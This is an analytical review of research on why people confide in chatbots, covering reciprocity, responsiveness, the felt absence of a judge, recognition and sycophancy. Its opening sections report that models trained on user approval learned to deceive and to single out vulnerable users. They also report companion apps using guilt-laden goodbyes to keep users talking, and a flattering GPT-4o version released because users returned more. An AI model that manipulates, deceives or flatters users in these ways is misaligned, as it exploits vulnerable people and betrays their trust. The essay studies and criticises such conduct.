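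In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A chatbot tuned for engagement could similarly learn to pry only with people who respond well to prying, such as those with nobody else to talk to. An A/B test would then show a small average effect, although a few users might be telling the chatbot nearly everything. This is speculative, because real users may behave differently from simulated ones, and the models in the study were rewarded for approval, not for long conversations.

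### Unprompted messages and appeals at goodbye

When a user stops replying, a companion app can send a message of its own. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) analyses a companion deployment in which users answered 22% of these messages within an hour, while 73% of ordinary replies led to another message from the user. The comparison favours ordinary replies because they go to people who are already in a conversation.

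That system also sent fewer than 1% of the unprompted messages it drafted. It was least likely to send messages based on a memory, such as "you mentioned last week that...", and users answered only 22 of the 123 it sent. These seem the most likely of the unprompted messages to draw out something personal, but there is no sign in this small sample that they bring people back better than other messages do.

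Other apps try to keep the user from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp said goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps and classified the responses. They counted a response as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye. PolyBuzz gave such responses 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, never did.

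The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, and it would be 31% with Flourish included. A language model wrote the user's side of each conversation, and the goodbye came from a prepared list, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". This method has the advantage of testing every app with much the same user. But the figures describe how the apps respond to a new user after four exchanges, which could differ from how they respond to someone who has been confiding in them for a year.

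De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the appeals work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered a randomly chosen sixth of them with a polite farewell and the rest with one of five appeals modelled on the apps. After the polite farewell, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. After the other appeals, they sent an average of 0.9 to 1.6 messages.

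The study found that manipulative goodbyes increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the multiple is large because people sent almost nothing after a polite farewell. The most effective appeal gained about three messages and 80 seconds. The researchers attribute the effect to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and in a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

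This is good evidence that a chatbot's wording can prolong a conversation, but it does little to show that prolonging it produces disclosure. People who received the most effective appeal wrote an average of 17 words afterwards, which leaves little room for a confession. One participant, for example, wrote "Sure what is it?" If appeals at goodbye elicit much disclosure, they probably do so by drawing people back into a long conversation, which the experiment cut off after ten minutes.

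Which of these appeals a chatbot keeps using may depend on what it is tuned for. In a further experiment, people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 70 for those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", 46 for those who read a neutral goodbye, and 43 for those who read a promise of one more thing to say. A company tuning for long conversations might keep both appeals, while one tuning for return visits would have reason to drop the needy one and keep the one that excites curiosity.

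It is unclear whether tuning produced the appeals. De Freitas and colleagues say they could come from optimising the model, developers' instructions or side effects of further training. The models may also have learned them from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. On Character.AI, where users write the characters, a character may be possessive because its description calls for it. Two years earlier, Chai had published a method for keeping people in conversation, yet its app produced the fewest appeals of the five that produced any.

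### What companies say they tune for

Chai and Meta treat engagement as a proper goal for a social chatbot. Irvine and colleagues argue that such a chatbot is meant to entertain, and that people who are entertained will keep talking. This is a fair point about role-play and games, but it is less convincing when the chatbot is someone's confidant, because people can also keep talking out of distress or, as the goodbye experiments suggest, irritation.

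OpenAI, by contrast, says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It says that less time in the product is often a sign of success, and it announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

In the same statement, OpenAI says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits also measure engagement, so the statement rejects one kind of engagement tuning but leaves room for another. The two kinds do differ, as Chai's thirty-day test showed, and people do return to useful things. But they also return to things that flatter them or that they have come to depend on, and a count of return visits can't distinguish between these reasons.

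Return visits appear to have influenced at least one release. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o known internally as "HH" did best in A/B tests in 2025 because users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that it was sycophantic, or overly flattering and agreeable. Management released it anyway in late April, then withdrew it after a public backlash. In its August statement, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made the model too agreeable and said it had changed how it uses feedback.

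### Ordinary helpfulness as a rival explanation

A chatbot can be warm and ask personal questions without being tuned for engagement. Someone rating two replies to a message about a bad day may well prefer the one that asks what happened, and training on such ratings would then favour replies like it. The model was also trained on a lot of text in which kind people ask such questions. If this is enough to explain the questions, a company that never looked at session length would end up with much the same chatbot.

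Han and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation. Their baseline model, which asked the unhappy user what was on their mind, was rewarded during that training only for helpfulness and safety, not for hearts. It also asked the most questions of the three models they compared. OpenAI gives a reason for asking questions that is unrelated to engagement. It says in its August statement that if someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions instead of giving an answer. The user will probably reveal a good deal about the relationship in the process.

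Helpfulness can't easily explain everything, though, because a rater looking for helpful replies seems unlikely to prefer a chatbot that begs the user not to leave. The two explanations are also compatible. Training for helpfulness may produce many warm replies that end with a question, and selection for continued conversation may then make them more common. In the worked example, the chatbot has to be able to write reply B before the software can choose it.

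A company could separate the two by training two copies of the same model for helpfulness and rewarding only one of them for keeping the conversation going. It could then compare how often each copy asks personal questions that the user's request doesn't require, and what users tell each one. Outsiders could answer part of this, because Irvine and colleagues released their models and anonymised conversations from the app. A researcher could give Chai's reward model thousands of pairs of replies that differ only in whether they end with a personal question. If the replies with the question consistently scored higher, Chai's method would have favoured them.

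## Why people answer: reciprocity, responsiveness and the absence of a judge

People may answer a chatbot's personal questions because it has already told them something about itself, because its replies make them feel understood, or because nobody seems to be judging them. Researchers have tested each of these explanations on machines, but using different measures. Some looked at what people disclosed, and others asked people how close they felt to the machine or how afraid they were of opening up. A chatbot can change one of these without changing the others.

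### Reciprocity

In their 1973 book *Social Penetration*, the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out a theory of how people become close. As Jiang (2024) explains in *Self-Disclosure to AI*, the theory is usually illustrated with an onion. The outer layers hold things like a person's taste in music, and the inner ones hold fears and shame. Two people start with the outer layers and move inwards as they trust each other more. At each step, they weigh the possible benefits of saying more against the risks.

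Reciprocity, the tendency to answer another's disclosure with one of similar intimacy, keeps this process going. If a new colleague admits that he finds the job hard, it becomes safer for you to admit the same, because he has shown trust and now has as much to lose as you do. Small steps work best, since you might have changed the subject if he had started by telling you about his bankruptcy.

A chatbot has no personal experiences to confide and nothing to lose, so the theory gives people little reason to reciprocate. Jiang doubts that the theory fully applies to machines, because only the human has deeper layers to reveal, and warns that users may feel a "false sense of connection". But people may still return a chatbot's confidences out of habit. Clifford Nass and other communication researchers proposed in the 1990s that people apply social rules to machines that behave socially, without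 considering whether the rules make sense.

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found signs of this habit with very simple software. A computer interviewed people about themselves, and for some of them it introduced its questions with information about itself, such as its performance. These people revealed more intimate information than those whose computer only asked questions, although it is hard to say what would count as an equally intimate reply to a computer's specifications. People were also more forthcoming when the interview moved gradually from casual to intimate subjects, as Altman and Taylor's theory predicts. In a second experiment, Moon found that such exchanges could affect how consumers behaved in later interactions.

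Lee, Yamashita and colleagues (2020) tested reciprocity over a longer period in *"I Hear You, I Feel You"*. They had 47 university students in Japan use a chatbot for three weeks. It asked all of them about their day and, every other day, asked sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them. With two of the three groups, the chatbot made small talk before the sensitive questions, describing deep feelings and experiences of its own to one group and keeping to more general remarks with the other. It disclosed nothing about itself while asking the sensitive questions, so any effect on the answers had to carry over from the small talk.

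Students whose chatbot disclosed the most gave deeper answers throughout the study. They also enjoyed the conversations more and felt more intimacy with the chatbot. Depth is a rating of what the students wrote, so it is better evidence about disclosure than a questionnaire would be.

However, each group had only 15 or 16 students, and the third group had no small talk. Its members therefore talked less with the chatbot each day and also learned less about it, so it is fairer to compare the two groups that had small talk. The researchers had also told all the students that the chatbot drew on a human counsellor's background and experience, so some may have felt that they were responding to a person's confidences.

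*Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, by Park, Park and Seo, avoided the problem of unequal conversations by having two chatbots ask students the same questions about stress. Only one chatbot shared worries of its own first, and students who talked to it named the sources of their stress more concretely. Stress levels assessed from their conversations also matched a standard questionnaire to within one point in 94% of cases, compared with 86% for the other chatbot. This suggests that their answers were more informative, which is useful to a counselling service, but a concrete answer about exams isn't necessarily intimate.

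Reciprocity can also fail to increase disclosure. In the pipe-fitting experiment by Pineda and colleagues, people disclosed more to the robot arm that said less about itself, and in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, the reciprocal chatbots collected less information than those that asked directly. Talking about oneself takes up time the other person could have used to talk, and an invented past may put people off once they notice it is invented.

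### An AI that discloses more than people do

Current language models can invent a much more convincing past. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reported two randomised studies with 492 university students in Germany. Each student exchanged written answers with a partner of the same gender in what looked like a live conversation. The questions came from the Fast Friends Procedure, in which psychologists have strangers take turns answering personal questions to make them feel close.

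The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, half from six real students and half from PaLM 2, a Google language model that they had told to invent six students and answer as each of them. Random delays made it seem as if someone were typing.

All 322 participants in the first study believed they were talking to a person. Some got eight small-talk questions and the others got eight deeper ones, such as one about their most treasured memory. They then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping. After the deeper questions, the average rating was 4.48 for partners whose answers came from the AI and 3.85 for human partners. After small talk, the averages were 3.82 and 4.33, but this difference was not statistically significant.

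Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better because it disclosed more. They measured disclosure with software that calculates the share of words referring to the writer, to emotions or to social life. The AI's answers to the deeper questions scored 38, compared with 32 for the real students' answers, although nobody had instructed the AI to be open or emotional. Participants felt closer to partners with higher scores. Participants' own answers also scored slightly higher when their partner's answers came from the AI, 34.8 compared with 33.3.

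This pattern fits reciprocity but doesn't establish it. The researchers randomised who wrote the answers but not how much the answers disclosed, and the AI's answers may also have been warmer or better written. The difference in the participants' own scores was only just significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The researchers also write in their discussion that participants who disclosed more felt closer to the partner, but their results show no significant association between disclosure and closeness.

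The measure is crude. It counts every word in "I love my sister" as disclosure, but only one word in "I drink before breakfast." The score can therefore rise by a point or two without anyone revealing a secret.

In the second study, the researchers tested how believing that the partner is an AI affects closeness. They told 170 new participants that their partner was an AI, though about half of them received answers from the real students, and combined this group with the participants from the first study who had answered the deeper questions. People felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI, with an average closeness of 3.72 compared with 4.17 among those who believed they had a human partner, but their closeness still rose by about a point during the conversation.

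The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this description. With the human label, the AI's answers produced 0.63 points more closeness than the real students' answers. With the AI label, both sets of answers must have averaged about 3.7, judging from the published figures for the whole study. But the label's effect on the AI's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), so the "only" is less certain than the title suggests.

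The label had almost no effect on how personal participants' writing was, at least by the word measure. They scored 34.1 whichever partner they believed they had. Those who thought they were writing to an AI wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198, so they disclosed slightly less in total. The researchers take the shorter writing as a sign of lower motivation.

### Responsiveness

None of these participants got a response to anything they had written, because the partner's answers already existed. They came to feel closer to someone who had never read a word of theirs. Real chatbots do respond, and another theory of intimacy suggests that this matters a great deal. In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver described intimacy as a process that runs roughly as follows:

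1. One person reveals something personal, especially a feeling.
2. The other person responds.
3. The first person interprets the response, and may or may not feel understood, accepted and cared for.
4. If they do, they feel closer and become more willing to reveal something else.

The process depends on how the speaker interprets the response, so it is easier to apply to machines than Altman and Taylor's theory is. A chatbot doesn't need to understand or care about anybody as long as its replies give that impression. Suppose a woman writes that she froze during a presentation she had practised all week. "Presentations can be stressful, so here are five tips" would be a reasonable reply to almost anyone. "How awful, after you'd practised all week" refers to something she said, so she is more likely to feel that it was meant for her.

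Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva tested this process in two experiments published in 2026. In one, 163 people in Italy talked with a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers told the chatbot to be warm and empathetic, told it to be factual and avoid emotional language, or gave it no instructions about style. People who got the warm version felt closer to it and found it more humanlike and empathetic. They also reported a greater sense of belonging, according to Dolan's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (2026). The version without style instructions produced about the same results as the factual one.

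The other experiment, with 158 people, varied the topic as well as the style. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deeper ones adapted from the Fast Friends Procedure, and responded in either the warm or the factual style. The warm style again made people feel closer to the chatbot. Deeper questions did so only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, people who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and people who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

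These results support Reis and Shaver's account of how closeness develops. They are less informative about why people open up, because closeness was the main outcome and the increase in disclosure came from asking deeper questions. The evidence linking disclosure and feeling understood to closeness is also correlational, since the researchers could randomly assign topics and styles but not how much people disclosed or how understood they felt. Someone who already liked the chatbot might have told it more and judged its replies more favorably. As Dolan points out, these were also single, brief conversations.

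*A Robot That Listens* tested more directly whether good listening deepens disclosure. The robot asked nine questions and had three ways of listening. In the least responsive, it only asked the questions, and in the most responsive, it also gave small acknowledgements and a reply that reflected what the person had said. The language model that wrote these replies was told not to ask any questions, so follow-up questions can't account for the results. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated each answer from 1 to 3 for how much information, thought and feeling it contained.

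People rated the robot that gave full replies as more attentive than the one that only asked questions (an average of 3.4 versus 2.45 on a four-point scale). They also said more to it, with a median of 625.5 utterances compared with 249.

The evidence that participants revealed anything deeper is weak. The main tests found no significant difference between the three groups in information (p = 0.056), thoughts (p = 0.501) or feelings (p = 0.147). The researchers had predicted that disclosure would increase with the robot's attentiveness, so it was reasonable to also test for a steady rise across the groups. That test gave barely significant results for information (p = 0.049) and feelings (p = 0.046), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three scales. With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But the abstract's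 statement that people "exhibited the highest self-disclosures" with the most attentive robot is stronger than the evidence supports.

People also felt no closer to the robot that listened best and didn't rate it as significantly more empathetic, which is surprising if responsiveness creates intimacy. The researchers suggest that nine questions were too few. But Telari and colleagues found an effect after eight minutes, so the studies' different results may have more to do with the robot, or with how strongly the two styles contrasted.

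Together, the experiments give good reason to think that responsive replies make conversations more pleasant and some reason to think they make them longer. It is still unclear whether they also lead people to share more intimate things. Their effect may also depend on who people think is responding. In earlier research that Kleinert and colleagues describe, people preferred an AI's responses to an emotional situation over human ones, but preferred the human ones once they knew the others came from an AI.

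### The absence of a judge

People have good reasons not to confide in each other. They worry about what the other person will think, they don't want to be a burden, and sometimes the response is disappointing, as Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* points out. A machine seems to remove at least the first two reasons, which could explain why people answer a chatbot that gives mediocre replies and has told them nothing about itself.

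In the 1990s Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler combined the results of many studies and found that people disclosed more on computer forms than by traditional methods, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. They thought computers gave people an illusion of privacy, including "the impression that responses 'disappear' into the computer".

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) separated two reasons why people could disclose more to a computer. One is that nobody else is in the room, and the other is that they don't believe anybody is following their answers. The paper cites a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on paper and seals it in an envelope. The interviewer is sitting opposite them and someone will eventually open the envelope, but people still answer more honestly this way, apparently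 in good part because nobody reacts at the time.

To test the effect of belief alone, Gratch and colleagues invited adults to a health interview with a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen who asked questions aloud. They told some participants that a computer controlled her, and others that a colleague in another room controlled her and could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether a person or a computer actually controlled her. Participants then completed questionnaires about how afraid they had been to disclose things and about their tendency to present themselves in a favourable light, which psychologists call impression management.

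People who believed that a computer was in control scored lower on both. Who was actually in control affected only how usable participants found the system. In a second 2014 article, which appears to describe the same experiment, Lucas and colleagues reported that those who believed a computer was in control also showed sadness more intensely and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The article attributed the effect to the sense that "no one is observing or judging", a phrase that Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes.

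Without the observers' ratings of behaviour, the experiment would show only that people felt less afraid. USC Today, the university's news site, reported that people were more honest about their symptoms, but none of the experiment's measures can establish that what they said was true.

There are two other reasons for caution. The researchers analysed 154 of the 239 participants. They dropped some because the hidden operator had found out what the participant believed, and others because the participants didn't believe what they had been told. After these exclusions, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. The comparison was also with a stranger watching and listening from another room, which many people would find more uncomfortable than talking to a friend.

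### The stranger on the train

People sometimes confide in strangers. A man may tell the passenger beside him about an affair because she doesn't know his wife and will get off at the next station. Psychologists call this the "stranger on the train" phenomenon, and it happens partly because the encounter will have no consequences.

A chatbot that claims to forget everything might have a similar effect. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" and said it wouldn't remember the conversation with one that introduced itself as a companion and said it would. The 127 participants each had two short chats about a day apart, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies and tastes.

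People were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion only when the first chat was about loneliness. Comfort in that chat averaged about 5.9 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion, and some people found the companion's questions intrusive. When the first chat was about hobbies and the second about loneliness, comfort in the second chat did not differ significantly between the two, and people enjoyed that chat more with the companion. One participant said that the "safe/easy" topics had made it easier to open up later. The same gradual approach worked with Moon's computer.

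Greater comfort did not clearly lead to more disclosure. People said they were about equally honest with both chatbots. They wrote more to the stranger, an average of 84 words compared with 71, but the difference was not significant. The researchers chose not to read the conversations, so they can't say whether the answers to the stranger were more intimate. The stranger also said that forgetting would help it stay free of judgement, so the researchers can't separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of this promise.

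The study also shows that such a promise may mean little. The chatbot would not remember the conversation, but the software logged everything that people wrote to the stranger, for debugging and to count words.

### Speaking freely to what doesn't seem to count

Cotton (2026), in *Digital Dirty Laundry*, offers a different explanation, that people will confide even in a familiar listener if they regard that listener as unimportant. In Cotton's example, the mystery novel *Blanche on the Lam*, a Black domestic worker learns secrets that the members of a wealthy white household hide from each other, because they don't consider her worth deceiving. Cotton argues that chatbots are in a similar position. People confide in them because they assume that a chatbot can't judge or remember and that telling it has no consequences, not because they trust it in any strong sense. A new mother might therefore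 tell a chatbot that she regrets having a child.

This argument is philosophical, not experimental, but Cotton cites some evidence for it. More than 7% of conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of ChatGPT logs, involve sexual topics. People also type things into search engines that they would never say in public, though few think of a search engine as a friend. However, the people in WildChat had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, and many sexual requests are for fiction. Cotton also mentions a Samsung engineer who pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, but that may simply have been careless use of a tool.

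The argument fits general assistants better than companion systems. About half of the Character.AI users surveyed by Zhang and colleagues described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner", so it evidently mattered to them. But a chatbot can matter to someone and still be cut off from the people whose opinion they fear. A woman who loves her AI companion may tell it about her debts because it has no contact with her mother. If so, people speak freely because the chatbot is unconnected to the rest of their lives, which would also explain why people confide in strangers on trains.

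Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a short review of research on conversational interfaces, describes a study of the "machine heuristic", the belief that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Participants who held this belief more strongly were more likely to disclose personal information to a conversational system. The belief concerns security as well as judgement, and a person could reasonably hold one part without the other, for example by trusting that a chatbot can't gossip while recognising that its operator can lose data.

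### When belief about the partner makes little difference

In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had people talk online about either their feelings or plain facts, and told them that their partner was either a chatbot or a person. Talking about feelings had much the same effects afterwards whichever partner people believed they had. This suggests that the absence of a judge is not all that matters, because if it were, the effects should have depended heavily on whether people thought they were talking to a machine.

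Trained people wrote all the replies in this experiment, including those of the supposed chatbot. This helps isolate the effect of belief, since neither group got better replies, but it also means that nobody talked to a real chatbot. The chatbots of 2018 would probably have done worse. Current language models can produce replies that people find very empathetic, but the experiment can't show that they would have the same effects.

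Ho and colleagues mainly studied how disclosure affected people afterwards, so people may still find it easier to start disclosing to a machine. Two people could feel equally relieved after talking about a divorce, even if one of them would never have brought it up with a person.

### How a machine can be both less close and less frightening

The experiments that changed what people believed about their partner seem to disagree, partly because they measured different outcomes.

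| Study | Beliefs compared | Outcome measured | Effect of believing in a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Written answers from an AI or a student | Closeness | Lower |
| | | Length of answers | Shorter |
| | | Share of disclosing words | No significant difference |
| Gratch and colleagues | Interviewer controlled by a computer or a person | Fear of disclosure and impression management | Both lower |
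| Lucas and colleagues | The same | Willingness to disclose, as rated by observers | Higher |
| Ho and colleagues | Chat partner a chatbot or a person | Effects of talking about feelings | Little difference |

People can feel less close to a machine than to a person and also less afraid of it. Altman and Taylor's idea that people weigh gains against losses suggests how these feelings could combine. Suppose someone discloses something when the expected gain, which might be comfort or closeness, is greater than the expected loss, which might be shame. Believing that the partner is a machine may lower both. It lowers the expected loss because the machine won't think less of them. It may lower the expected gain because being understood by a machine is worth less to them, or because approval means little from something that can't disapprove. The belief makes disclosure more attractive only if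 it lowers the expected loss by more than the expected gain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man would gain 5 from telling a person about a treasured memory and lose 1 through embarrassment. Telling a machine might gain him 3 and lose him nothing, so he would prefer the person, for a net gain of 4 instead of 3. If he told a person about his drinking, he might again gain 5 but lose 7, so he would tell a machine instead, where he might gain 3 and lose only 1.

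On this account, machines should have the greatest advantage on shameful subjects and little or none on harmless ones. Older research on computer forms found this pattern. The account would also explain why the AI label didn't increase disclosure in Kleinert and colleagues' study, which asked about things like treasured memories and friendship, while believing the interviewer was a computer helped in an interview about mental health.

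These studies differ in many other ways, however. One used typed answers and another used speech. Their participants were German students in 2024 and American adults a decade earlier, and attitudes to AI changed a great deal in between. A proper test would tell a random half of participants that their partner was a machine, ask everyone both harmless and shameful questions, and measure closeness, fear and the depth of the answers.

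If the account is right, making a chatbot more humanlike, with a face and a warm manner, might make people feel closer to it but also remind them of someone who could judge them. In one experiment that Cox describes, people were more likely to disclose something shameful to a voice without a body than to an animated or human interviewer. Cox acknowledges that results from other studies of humanlike presence are mixed. This may be because a face encourages disclosure on some subjects and discourages it on others, or because the effects are small and depend on details of the design.

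## Recognition-seeking: disclosure as a wish to be seen

Recognition-seeking is disclosure motivated by the wish to be seen as one is and affirmed by someone whose judgement one respects. This wish is one possible reason people want to share their secrets, whereas the absence of a judge may explain only why they dare to tell a chatbot. Seeking recognition from a chatbot is puzzling, because people find the machine safe when they think nobody is there to judge them, yet recognition seems to need somebody there.

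### What recognition is

According to Axel Honneth's *Recognition* (1998), philosophers have thought since ancient times that a good life depends partly on other people's regard, but only G. W. F. Hegel made recognition fundamental. In Hegel's best-known illustration, from 1807, two people fight for recognition until one submits and becomes the other's slave. The master now has someone who looks up to him, but this is worth little because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* explains, a slave doesn't count as an autonomous and competent judge.

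Honneth distinguishes three kinds of recognition. Love from family and friends gives people self-confidence, equal rights give them self-respect, and esteem for what they accomplish gives them self-esteem. According to the *Translator's Introduction to Axel Honneth, The Struggle for Recognition*, people can gain these only through recognition "by someone whom one also recognizes". The philosopher Charles Taylor called recognition a "vital human need", because people find it hard to value themselves when others persistently demean them.

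Recognition differs from several other things a person might want from a listener. Suppose a nurse tells someone that she has been stealing painkillers from her ward. She gets recognition if the listener understands what she did to her patients and still regards her as someone worth knowing, even if they strongly disapprove of the thefts. She gets attention if they listen, approval if they think she was right, and comfort if their kindness makes her feel better. She gets relief if it helps just to have said it, which she might also get by writing it down and burning the page.

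### Why the secret has to come out

A colleague who doesn't know about the painkillers may admire the nurse, but the nurse can always think, "You wouldn't say that if you knew." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with esteem for other cultures, which arguably isn't real esteem without accurate knowledge of them. Acceptance can settle the nurse's doubt only if the listener knows what she doubts about herself. The wish for recognition therefore gives her a reason to reveal what she has the strongest motive to hide.

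Hegel also wrote a passage about confession, which Robert Stern interprets in *Is Hegelian recognition second-personal?* (2021) as a story about a wrongdoer and someone who condemns him. The wrongdoer notices that his judge is no better than he is, so he confesses and expects a similar confession in return. The judge at first refuses, then relents, and the two forgive each other. On Stern's reading, the wrongdoer wants the judge to admit that they are both sinners and that neither is in a position to judge, rather than to let him off as a superior would.

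A chatbot can't offer this kind of recognition, because it has never stolen anything or been ashamed. If it tells the nurse "I've done things like that too", that is false. It may never condemn her, but the reason isn't the fellow feeling that eventually leads Hegel's judge to stop judging.

In Reis and Shaver's account of intimacy, a person needs to feel understood as well as accepted. William Swann's self-verification theory, from the 1980s, holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. In some later experiments, people with a low opinion of themselves tended to prefer a partner who had judged them unfavourably. If the nurse thinks she is a coward and a chatbot calls her brave, she may feel misunderstood and tell it something worse to correct it.

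### A listener who isn't there

In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (2026), Raveendhran and Foulk attribute people's lower fear of judgement by an AI to the expectation that it has little capacity to feel and no social motive to judge. If people discount an AI's condemnation for that reason, they should discount its acceptance too, which makes the wish to be seen by one more puzzling.

A thought experiment helps separate recognition from comfort. Suppose a woman opens her diary and finds a reply under last night's entry, "I don't think any less of you." If her sister wrote it, she may be horrified, and then moved that her sister knows and still loves her. If a device in the diary printed it, she has nothing to fear, but she has learned nothing about how anyone regards her. She may still find the words soothing. How much less they mean to her once she discovers the device is a rough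 measure of how much she wanted recognition.

One answer to the puzzle is that users treat the chatbot as a person, such as the "friend" or "partner" that many Character.AI users described to Zhang and colleagues. This removes some of the safety, since a friend can be disappointed in you. A user might avoid this by imagining a friend who cares but never condemns, though then the recognition would be imagined too. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) tentatively proposes "nonconscious recognition", partly because everything an AI produces derives from human sources. But the people whose writing trained the model knew nothing about the nurse.

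Another answer is that users want the feeling of recognition and don't much mind whether it is real. In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) similarly defend simulated empathy by considering how it makes people feel. Several experiments are relevant to this view.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave them a reply from either a person or an AI. They varied the label separately, so some AI replies were labelled as human and some human replies as AI. People felt more heard when the reply came from the AI, but less heard when it was labelled as AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people who received accurately labelled replies felt equally heard by either.

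*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which more than 6,000 people rated the same messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply also found it less empathic. People therefore feel heard partly because they believe a person has heard them.

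People's choices suggest the same thing. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine situations such as a father dying just before they could tell him how much they cared. Participants then chose between a reply from a person and one from an AI, both accurately labeled.

| Who wrote the human replies | How often participants chose the human | AI's lead in making them feel heard (seven-point scale) |
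|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| Crisis responders and writers selected for their empathy | 62.1% | 0.21 |

The AI's large lead over the students mostly disappeared when it was compared with better human writers. Participants in both studies still preferred the human replies, even though the AI replies they chose made them feel more heard. This would make sense if they wanted something besides feeling heard. However, the preference was modest, and nobody in these two studies had a secret at stake. The researchers describe the same paradox across four studies, including one in which people wrote about their own lives.

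People may prefer empathy from other people for reasons other than a wish for recognition. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) argues that people value empathy as a sign of how others will treat them in future. A friend who sits up with you tonight will probably help you next month too, whereas a chatbot's sympathy takes it no effort and predicts little. But the human writers in Wenger and colleagues' experiments were strangers whom participants had no evident reason to expect to deal with again. Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the students had, which is hard for an account based on effort to explain. Perry could reply that people respond to signs of commitment out of habit, even from strangers.

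The remaining answer is that users are rehearsing. A man might tell a chatbot that he is gay to find out how the words sound before he says them to his father. He wants recognition from his father and needs the chatbot only for practice. If this is common, telling a chatbot should make people more likely to tell a person afterwards.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence against this. In the study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a neutral AI or a sycophantic one, which actively agreed with their views. They then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect) and expected to need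 more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). But the study measured expectations, not whether people went on to have the conversation. A chatbot that encouraged them to have it might do better.

### Sycophancy as a substitute

A sycophantic AI may imitate recognition convincingly. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what they wanted from an AI and from someone close to them. Participants wanted emotional support and affirmation of their strengths much more from the person. Yet when other participants talked to the two AIs, the sycophantic one provided more of both than the neutral one, although it was no more informative.

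The researchers then had 1,364 people talk to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, or to no AI. People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI from the start, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one, even though neither AI retained anything between conversations. Talking to the sycophantic AI didn't make people feel more understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who had the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they didn't spend less time with others. When 500 new participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI. Those who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best.

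Whether they were right to feel understood is another matter. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 50% chance that her thefts are forgivable. She tells a friend who would accept 90% of forgivable acts and 30% of unforgivable ones, and the friend accepts her. By Bayes' rule, the chance that her thefts are forgivable rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If she tells a confidant who accepts 90% of acts of either kind, the chance remains at 0.5, because he would probably have accepted her whatever she had done. His kindness may comfort her, but she learns nothing about herself from it.

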